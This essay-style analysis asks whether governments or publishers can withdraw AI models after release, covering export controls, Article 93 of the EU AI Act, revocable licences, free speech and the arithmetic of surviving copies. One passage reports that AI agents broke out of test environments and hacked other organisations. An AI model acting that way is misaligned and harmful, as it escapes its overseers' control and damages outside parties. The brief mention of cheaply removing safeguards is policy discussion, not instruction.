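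As with the gun files, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using Fable 5 counts as a release, since users receive answers but never see the weights. The department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also cited a provision about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality.

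The government's best reply is probably that access can gradually give away some of what a model can do through distillation, in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. But the export rules do not treat sharing a program's object code with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. A lawsuit filed on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls, challenged the order on these grounds.

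These rules could be even harder to apply to an open-weight model, because they exempt software that is already widely available. The Harvard Law Review mentions this exemption as a possible defence for Anthropic, but it seems to fit weights that anyone can download much better. The Commerce Department might have to write a specific exception to the exemption, as it did in 2020 for files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun.

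### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it. General-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots, can do many different tasks. The Act covers providers based outside the EU if they supply their models there, according to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

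Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that build on one another. The Commission's AI Office can first require a provider to hand over documents. If these are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model and demand access to it. It can then request measures under Article 93. Before requesting measures, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

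Although the Act calls them requests, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would be more than €9 billion. A company with large sales in Europe could hardly ignore such a fine, but the Commission might find little to collect in Europe from a small foreign laboratory that gives its models away.

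*Article 93* sets a surprisingly low threshold for its most drastic measure, the withdrawal or recall of a model. The European Commission can request steps to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has found a "serious and substantiated concern", but a request for withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". In practice the Commission would probably try the milder measures first, since a provider could challenge a sudden recall as disproportionate.

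It is also unclear what recalling a model would involve, because the EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the finished products that people use, whereas Article 93 applies to the models inside them. Under these definitions, a withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system from being supplied, and a recall is any measure that aims to get it returned or disabled.

If the Commission borrowed these definitions for models, a provider of a hosted model could both withdraw and recall it by turning off access. A provider of an open-weight model could delete its download page and tell known users to stop using the model. Because the definitions depend on a measure's aim, this might legally count as a recall even if nearly all copies survived.

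The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, but there is no sign that it has used Article 93. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) quoted a spokesperson on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests.

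A small staff may also slow the Commission. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The EU procedure would give a provider much more opportunity to respond to the evidence than Anthropic had in June. For a hosted model, the main drawback of the delay is that people can keep using it during the dialogue. If the model is open-weight, people can also keep downloading it, and they will still have their copies when the dialogue ends.

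### An order against an open-weight model

An order to withdraw an open-weight model would reach some copies much more easily than others.

| Where the model is | Could an order reach it? |
|---|---|
| The publisher's download page | Yes, if the publisher has staff, money or customers in the country |
| Large hosting platforms | Yes, for copies that the platform can recognise |
| Cloud services that run the model for customers | Yes, and each shutdown cuts off all of that service's users |
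| Businesses that use the model in their products | Yes, but officials have to identify them, and each has to find a replacement |
| Private copies | Hardly, unless possession is a crime and police find the copy |
| Foreign hosts | Only if they or their governments cooperate |
| Altered and renamed versions | Only if someone can show where they came from |

Article 93 would not cover all of the first four rows, because the Commission can make the request only to a model's provider. The Commission would need another law or voluntary help to reach a platform, a cloud company or a business user. Hosting platforms might well help. Although they left copies of WizardLM-2 online, they had no official finding that the model was dangerous.

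The publisher may also be beyond the government's reach. The foreword to a report by the chairs of two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) gives the example of Zhipu, a Chinese developer already under US trade restrictions. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete tools for exploiting software weaknesses. The company rated the model as about equal in ability to Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the chairs, users can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The US government could shut off Fable 5 in an evening, but it has no comparable way to withdraw Zhipu's model.

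Some American politicians want developers to be able to shut down any powerful model. A bill introduced on 23 July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down such models after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model could not comply once people had downloaded it. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, makes this point about a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which would have required safety measures after release that no developer of an open-weight model could provide. Requiring developers to be able to withdraw their models would in effect ban them from releasing open weights.

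### How long would it take to remove Chinese models?

The House chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on 20 November 2026. Their committees had investigated why American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, and used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor) as examples.

A developer may have little influence over the companies that use its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one, according to the House report. Airbnb's assistant could keep running if Alibaba withdrew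 Qwen, but an American order to Airbnb, or to the company that runs its servers, would stop it.

The chairs compare these models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

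The chairs estimate that replacing AI models "can take months of work", and say that tracing adapted versions is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported them as warning that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, but the report's foreword gives those figures for deeply embedded foreign technology, with Huawei and ZTE as the first example.

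A company that knows which model it is using could plausibly replace it within months. It would have to choose another model, customise it again and test the result, but it would not have to remove equipment from phone masts. Removing the models from the whole economy could take much longer, because companies may not know that software they buy contains a Chinese model. The committees found that much of the use was hard to track, and they grouped some of their recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". Good records would help officials find business users, but not people who run a model privately.

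It is unclear whether the US government will try to order the withdrawal of an AI model. In the summer of 2026 some officials suggested restrictions on Chinese open models, and the AI industry campaigned against them. A commentary in Tech Policy Press agreed that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argued that developers of open models, like any other developer, should have to reduce the risks before release.

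### Licences that a publisher can revoke

A publisher might also write a right to withdraw the model into its licence. Common open-source licences do not allow this, which is why Microsoft had no legal claim against people who copied WizardLM-2. A 2024 proposal, whose abstract appears on Digital Scholarship, would create a new kind of licence that lets contributors to an open model force users to update to the latest version, accept new limits on use, or stop using the model.

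Such a licence would be most useful against companies, because they have lawyers and many use software that checks the licences of the code they rely on. Under the proposal, these scanning tools and the platforms that host open-source projects would help implement the new licences. A company that received a notice to update would have a legal reason to act, unlike users of an ordinary open-weight model.

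However, the licence could not disable anyone's copy. To enforce it, a publisher would have to know who was using the model and be willing to sue them, possibly abroad. Copyright also may not cover weights, in which case a publisher may have no claim against someone who got a copy from a third party and never agreed to the terms. The new licence would not affect models already released under irrevocable licences. Developers might also avoid it, since a company that builds a product on a model wants to know that it can keep using that model.

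### Are model weights speech?

A US order against publishing weights would also face a First Amendment challenge, and courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. The Third Circuit's test for gun files, under which protection depends on whether the restricted use of code communicates ideas, gives some guidance, but that case was not about AI.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) makes a good case that model weights are not speech. Rozenshtein starts with why courts have protected source code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department refused permission under its export rules. The Ninth Circuit ruled in his favour because cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The ruling covered only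 source code. It no longer has legal force, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then settled, but it has strongly influenced other courts.

Weights do not fit this reasoning well. A programmer can read the source code of a small model and see what it does, but even an expert cannot understand billions of weights by reading them, and has to run the model or analyse it with other software. People share weights mainly so that computers can use them. It is also not enough that someone could learn from the file, as Krause later said about code in the gun-files case.

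Civil liberties groups disagree. The Center for Democracy and Technology told the US government that any rules on open models might have to be tailored to satisfy the First Amendment (CDT 2024). A joint comment led by the Center and Mozilla warned that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". This concern has some merit, because researchers study published weights to learn how models work and need the same weights to check one another's results. Rozenshtein replies that even if scientific data is protected, people mostly use weights to run a model.

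EFF's argument depends less on whether people can read the file. EFF argues that people need software tools to speak freely, so taking away the best AI models restricts their speech. Rozenshtein partly accepts this, noting that the government could not ban the sale of a video game just because nobody reads its object code, and that people may have a similar right to use AI models. In 2024 he answered that most people use hosted models and do not need the weights. That answer looks weaker after June 2026, when the government's order led Anthropic to shut off a hosted model for everyone within hours, while anyone with their own copy could have kept using it.

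A court might uphold an order to withdraw weights even if they are speech, by applying the less strict test that the New York courts used for DeCSS. A publisher could argue that an order leaving thousands of copies in circulation prevents too little harm to justify any restriction, but Kaplan rejected a similar argument about DeCSS.

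## Which kind of case model weights resemble

A court could forbid a publisher to supply model weights even if thousands of copies would survive, as Judge Kaplan did with DeCSS. Whether the order protected anyone would depend on what happened to the surviving copies and to the harm. Earlier attempts have had widely different results.

### The cases side by side

The table applies the five questions and the three measures of success to each case. "Delay" is how long the item had circulated before anyone tried to withdraw it.

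| Case | Holders traceable? | Free to copy? | Control point? | Holders willing? | Delay | Supply stopped? | Copies gone? | Harm fell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | Partly | No | Merck | Yes | 5 years | Yes | Probably nearly all | Yes, from then on |
| Takata airbags | Mostly | No | Carmakers | Mostly | Years | Gradually | 91% | Yes, but deaths continued |
| DeCSS | Rarely | Yes | None | No | About a month | No | No | Feared collapse did not happen |
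| Liberator gun files | Rarely | Yes | None after release | No | 3 days | By the publisher only | No | Unknown |
| Christchurch video | Rarely | Yes | Large platforms | Mixed | Under a day | Largely, on those platforms | No | Fewer accidental viewers |
| LLaMA | Rarely | Yes | Partial | No | 17 days | No | No | Unknown |
| WizardLM-2 | Rarely | Yes | Hosts, which did not act | No | Hours | By Microsoft only | No | Probably little to prevent |
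| Civitai models | Rarely | Yes | Civitai | No | Varied | Mostly, at first | No | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5 | No need | No | Anthropic | No need | 3 days | Yes | Users had none | Unknown |

Some of these entries are rough judgements. Nobody counted the Vioxx tablets left in bathroom cabinets, for example.

Legal victory, speed and the difference between an object and a file are all poor guides to whether a withdrawal succeeds. The film studios won in New York at trial and on appeal, yet DeCSS stayed easy to find. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within hours, but copies still spread. Merck waited years to withdraw Vioxx and did so without a court order, yet it then stopped supply almost at once. Fable 5 is a file, and Anthropic cut off every user in an evening.

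The results fit much better with whether users hold something they can copy for free. In all six cases where they did, copies survived. Of those six, only the Christchurch video and the Civitai models became much harder for ordinary users to find, and both times the companies that controlled the main source wanted the files gone. Holders' willingness to cooperate made the biggest difference with physical products. Merck could not have traced every Vioxx patient, but patients had good reason to stop taking the drug.

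Nine cases are too few to settle how much each factor matters, and they are not a fair sample. People remember DeCSS because the attempt to suppress it failed publicly. If a publisher deletes a file after ten downloads, the file may well disappear without anyone writing about it.

### The arithmetic of copying

The number of people who already have a file makes a large difference. Suppose that *N* people hold a withdrawn file and that each of them reposts it with probability *p*. The chance that one particular person does not repost it is 1 − *p*, so the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*N*. This gives:

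chance that the file stays publicly available = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If one holder in 10,000 would repost the file, the chance that at least one holder reposts it is about 10 per cent with 1,000 holders, 63 per cent with 10,000 and 99.995 per cent with 100,000.

Popular models pass these numbers quickly. Artifacts Hub, an index of open-weight models, showed 410,100 downloads of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, soon after its release on 4 September 2026. Many of these were probably repeat downloads. But even if only a tenth went to separate holders, the chance that the model would survive a withdrawal is about 98 per cent. That chance would fall below 50 per cent only if fewer than one holder in about 59,000 were willing to repost the model.

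Hosts can help by blocking or deleting reposts. Facebook's filter could have stopped at most 80 per cent of reposts of the Christchurch video. If hosts stopped that share, the chance would fall from 63 to 18 per cent with 10,000 holders, but only from 99.995 to 86 per cent with 100,000. Hosts can therefore help most when a file has not yet spread far.

The formula assumes that all holders are equally likely to repost and that they decide independently, but neither assumption is quite right. A well-publicised prosecution might frighten thousands of holders at once, which would make the file more likely to disappear. People who download a file to preserve it make it more likely to survive, because their *p* is close to 1. If one archivist with a 90 per cent chance of reposting joins the 1,000 holders in the first example, the file's chance of survival rises from 10 to 91 per cent.

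Such people exist and organise, as the Civitai volunteers did. Park (2026), in *LibreAGI*, describes a members-only BitTorrent archive that gives credit for keeping open-weight models available. The credit rises as other copies disappear, and a member who shares a model with only one live copy earns four times the basic rate. On 1 December 2026, the originals of all the models in the archive's public catalogue were still on Hugging Face, so members were copying the models before anyone had withdrawn them.

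Recalling cars works differently, because each repair removes some danger whatever other owners do. The next table compares recalling 100,000 cars with withdrawing a file from 100,000 holders, assuming that all the cars are equally dangerous and that one holder in 10,000 would repost the file.

| Share repaired or deleted | Danger left from the cars | Chance that the file stays public |
|---|---|---|
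| None | 100% | 99.995% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 63% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% |

Repairing cars reduces the danger in proportion to the number repaired, but persuading holders to delete a file achieves almost nothing unless nearly all of them comply. No publisher of a widely copied file seems to have come close to that. Unlike an airbag repair, which lasts, the gain from deletion is easy to lose, because a single repost lets the number of holders grow again.

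### Reasons to treat weights like a product

These calculations treat a model as a file that anyone can store, pass on and use. This describes DeCSS well, but it is less true of a very large AI model.

One obstacle to downloading model weights is the size of the files. In October 2026, Mistral AI released a model with 1 trillion parameters on Hugging Face, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, a model of that size takes up 2 terabytes and would take nearly two days to download at 100 megabits per second. That would discourage a casual user today, but file size will matter less as connections get faster, as happened with DVD films.

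People also compress models by storing each number less precisely. Pirate Face, a website that offers open-weight models through BitTorrent, lists a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters at 56 gigabytes and a compressed version at 12 gigabytes, which would take about 16 minutes to download on the same connection. The site also lists a 765-gigabyte model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but only one person was sharing it. Very large files may attract few volunteers, but this model is also on Hugging Face, so volunteers have little reason to share it yet.

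Running a large model is harder than storing it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight H100s, data-centre chips that cost about $25,000 each, even in a version that uses half the usual memory. The full version needs about twelve. Ordering the companies that run such a model for customers to stop would therefore cut off most people.

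This barrier is much lower for smaller models. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, and Solaiman and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that runs on a personal computer. The research organisation Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as capable as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to do well on particular tests. Even so, hardware costs seem to keep a given level of ability from home users for a year or two at most. A person can also store a large model until suitable hardware becomes affordable.

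Hosting is also concentrated. Most developers release their models on Hugging Face, and removing a model there would hinder many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But Mistral has released one model through BitTorrent, and Pirate Face and LibreAGI exist to keep models available if their main host removes them. Other users repackage models for home computers without planning for removal. 10a Labs found that 41 per cent of the altered models and copies it counted had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and gaming graphics cards.

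A better reason to compare weights with products is that companies would probably obey an order to stop using a model. The order would need a legal basis other than Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which applies only to the model's provider. If companies account for much of a model's use, their compliance could reduce that use sharply.

It would not stop people who ignore rules. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence prohibited. Law-abiding companies may also overlook adapted versions of a model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that by August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 models derived from Llama and 160,000 from Qwen.

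Finally, old models fall out of use, much as old cars go to the scrapyard. Hardly anyone needs the leaked LLaMA files now that better models are free. This may gradually reduce the harm from a withdrawn model even if nobody deletes it. But some models stay popular for years. Pirate Face shows 252 million downloads for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a 91-megabyte model from 2021 that compares the meaning of sentences. An old model also keeps all its abilities. Its ability to find software weaknesses may become less dangerous as companies fix them, but knowledge of how to make poison does not go out of date in the same way.

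Weights therefore most resemble a product when a model is too large for private users to run and businesses account for most of its use. The resemblance weakens as models get smaller or hardware gets cheaper.

### Reasons to treat weights like published code

In most other respects, weights spread as DeCSS and the gun files did. Weights may be even harder to withdraw, because many developers release them under licences that permanently allow anyone to copy them, whereas people who reposted DeCSS in the United States risked a lawsuit.

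But people could reproduce DeCSS without having the file. Its source code was short enough to retype from a printed copy, and programmers who understood how it worked could write their own versions. Neither is possible with weights. Typing a trillion numbers at one per second would take more than 31,000 years, and nobody can work out the numbers from a description of the model. If every copy of the file disappeared, the model would be gone unless its developer trained it again.

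This difference may not protect the public for long, because a rival can train another model that is just as capable. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the delay at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks that models can complete. The gap is longer for cyber abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index, performed as well as closed models had six or seven months earlier.

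These figures measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, but if a developer withdraws an open-weight model, a replacement may already exist. In OpenAI's tests before the August 2025 release of gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that open models from two Chinese companies did about as well. Those models would still have been available if every copy of gpt-oss-120b had been removed.

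Substitutes reduced the importance of DeCSS in much the same way. But hobbyists could write other programs to break CSS, whereas at most a few dozen organisations can afford to train a leading AI model. Governments might persuade or compel some of them not to release an equally capable model, which nobody could have done with the world's programmers. Several of those organisations are in China, however, so American or European action alone would not be enough.

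Overall, released weights resemble published code more than they resemble a product, because their code-like features determine whether the model survives at all. Their product-like features mostly delay wide use or make it less convenient. A hosted model is more like a car that its manufacturer can update remotely.

### Harm from many users and harm from one

Withdrawing a model may be worthwhile even if copies survive, depending on whether the harm comes from widespread use or could come from a single user.

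Some harms grow with the number of ordinary users. Each additional person who uses a model to make sexual images of women without their consent adds more victims. The same is true of spam, routine fraud and videos that traumatise people who come across them by accident. A takedown that makes half of casual users give up might prevent nearly half of the harm, even if every determined user keeps a copy. 404 Media described Civitai's ban on models of real people as a "major blow" to the people who made such images, although thousands of the models later reappeared elsewhere.

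Other kinds of harm need only one person, even if few others use the model. Someone who wants a model's help to make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers is likely to keep looking for a copy after a casual user would have given up.

Suppose that 100,000 people use a model, including 1,000 who use it for small frauds and five who are trying to cause mass deaths. The developer withdraws the model, and 90 per cent of the fraudsters stop because they cannot easily find another copy. This prevents most of the fraud. But if four of the five people trying to cause mass deaths keep looking until they find a copy, the risk of mass deaths has fallen by only a fifth.

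Hardware can change this calculation for the largest models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Zhipu (Z.AI) and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, argues that the cost and skill needed to run and modify these models concentrate the risk among well-resourced groups. These requirements exclude many impulsive people but few governments or criminal organisations. The framework also points out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, after which ordinary users need only download it.

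Some cases fit more than one category. A single skilled attacker can do serious damage with a model that finds software weaknesses, and ten thousand unskilled attackers can overwhelm the people who fix those weaknesses. DVD piracy was also a mixture, because one person could decrypt a film with DeCSS and many others could then download the film without using DeCSS themselves.

If removal cannot stop a single user from causing harm, the remaining defences lie outside the model. The framework says that once a released model proves unacceptably dangerous, the response has to shift to the wider "ecosystem". AI Frontiers gives examples of what could be done, such as security companies fixing software weaknesses and suppliers controlling the materials needed for weapons. These defences protect people from every model with the same ability, including those that nobody has withdrawn, but they may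 take years to build.

### Two lessons for release decisions

Because nobody can take released weights back, some people have concluded that developers should need more evidence of safety before a release, while others have concluded that governments should need strong evidence of danger before they block one.

The argument for gathering more evidence before release is that, as Zhipu and Concordia AI put it, a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Their framework recommends a stricter limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones. It also recommends testing what a skilled team could make the model do with further training, as well as how the released version behaves.

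The APPROVe trial's discovery about Vioxx came late but was still useful because Merck could stop supplying the drug. If a similar discovery about a model comes after its weights are public, a withdrawal will do much less. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* also concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release more important.

Waiting for proof of harm may also mean acting too late. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with dangerous abilities. Özcan and colleagues say that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that open models are safe, and that developers should release weights only with credible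 evidence that they can manage the risks.

Developers can collect some of this evidence by releasing a model in stages. Zhipu first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave the company several chances to stop before the weights were public, though releasing in stages does not guarantee that the final decision will be cautious.

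Opponents of blocking releases accept that weights cannot be recalled but deny that this alone justifies a ban. They argue, as in the case of the gun files, that if permanence and a possible danger were enough, nearly any release could be stopped. AI Frontiers argues that officials should weigh their confidence in a risk estimate as well as how bad the harm might be, and should restrict a model only when less burdensome measures cannot reduce an unacceptable risk. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) similarly calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

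The outcomes of past predictions give this side some support. DeCSS did not destroy the DVD, and there is little evidence of crimes involving the Liberator. But these examples have limited weight because nobody measured the harm properly in either case, and an AI model can do far more than decrypt a film or print a single-shot pistol.

Blocking a release also has drawbacks. Outside researchers cannot examine the model, and businesses become more dependent on a few hosted services. They can lose access to those services in one evening, as they did with Fable 5.

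Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that a government should be able to block a model's release only if there is clear evidence both that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it is with existing tools and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger. By "catastrophic" he means mass casualties or damage on a similar scale, not fraud or ordinary abuse. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that level, but he thought one eventually would.

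The second question is hard to satisfy when rivals are only months behind. If a comparable model is already public, blocking another protects hardly anyone, however dangerous both may be. According to Mozilla, officials in Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

The two sides disagree more about what should follow from testing than about testing itself. Buytaert reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. AI Frontiers would accept outside evaluations before release if they proved necessary. Without such tests, a government could rarely get the clear evidence Buytaert wants.

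The decision is hardest when a model is well ahead of every public one and its tests are inconclusive. Buytaert's rule would allow the developer to publish it, whereas Özcan and colleagues would have the developer wait. Publishing seems defensible if the feared harm grows with ordinary use, because later takedowns could still prevent some of it. The case for waiting is much stronger if the fear is that one person could cause mass deaths. Waiting a few months for further testing would do relatively little harm, and the developer could still publish afterwards. But if every leading model had to wait, open models would always trail closed ones, and AI Frontiers argues that everyone would then depend on a few large companies for the most capable AI.
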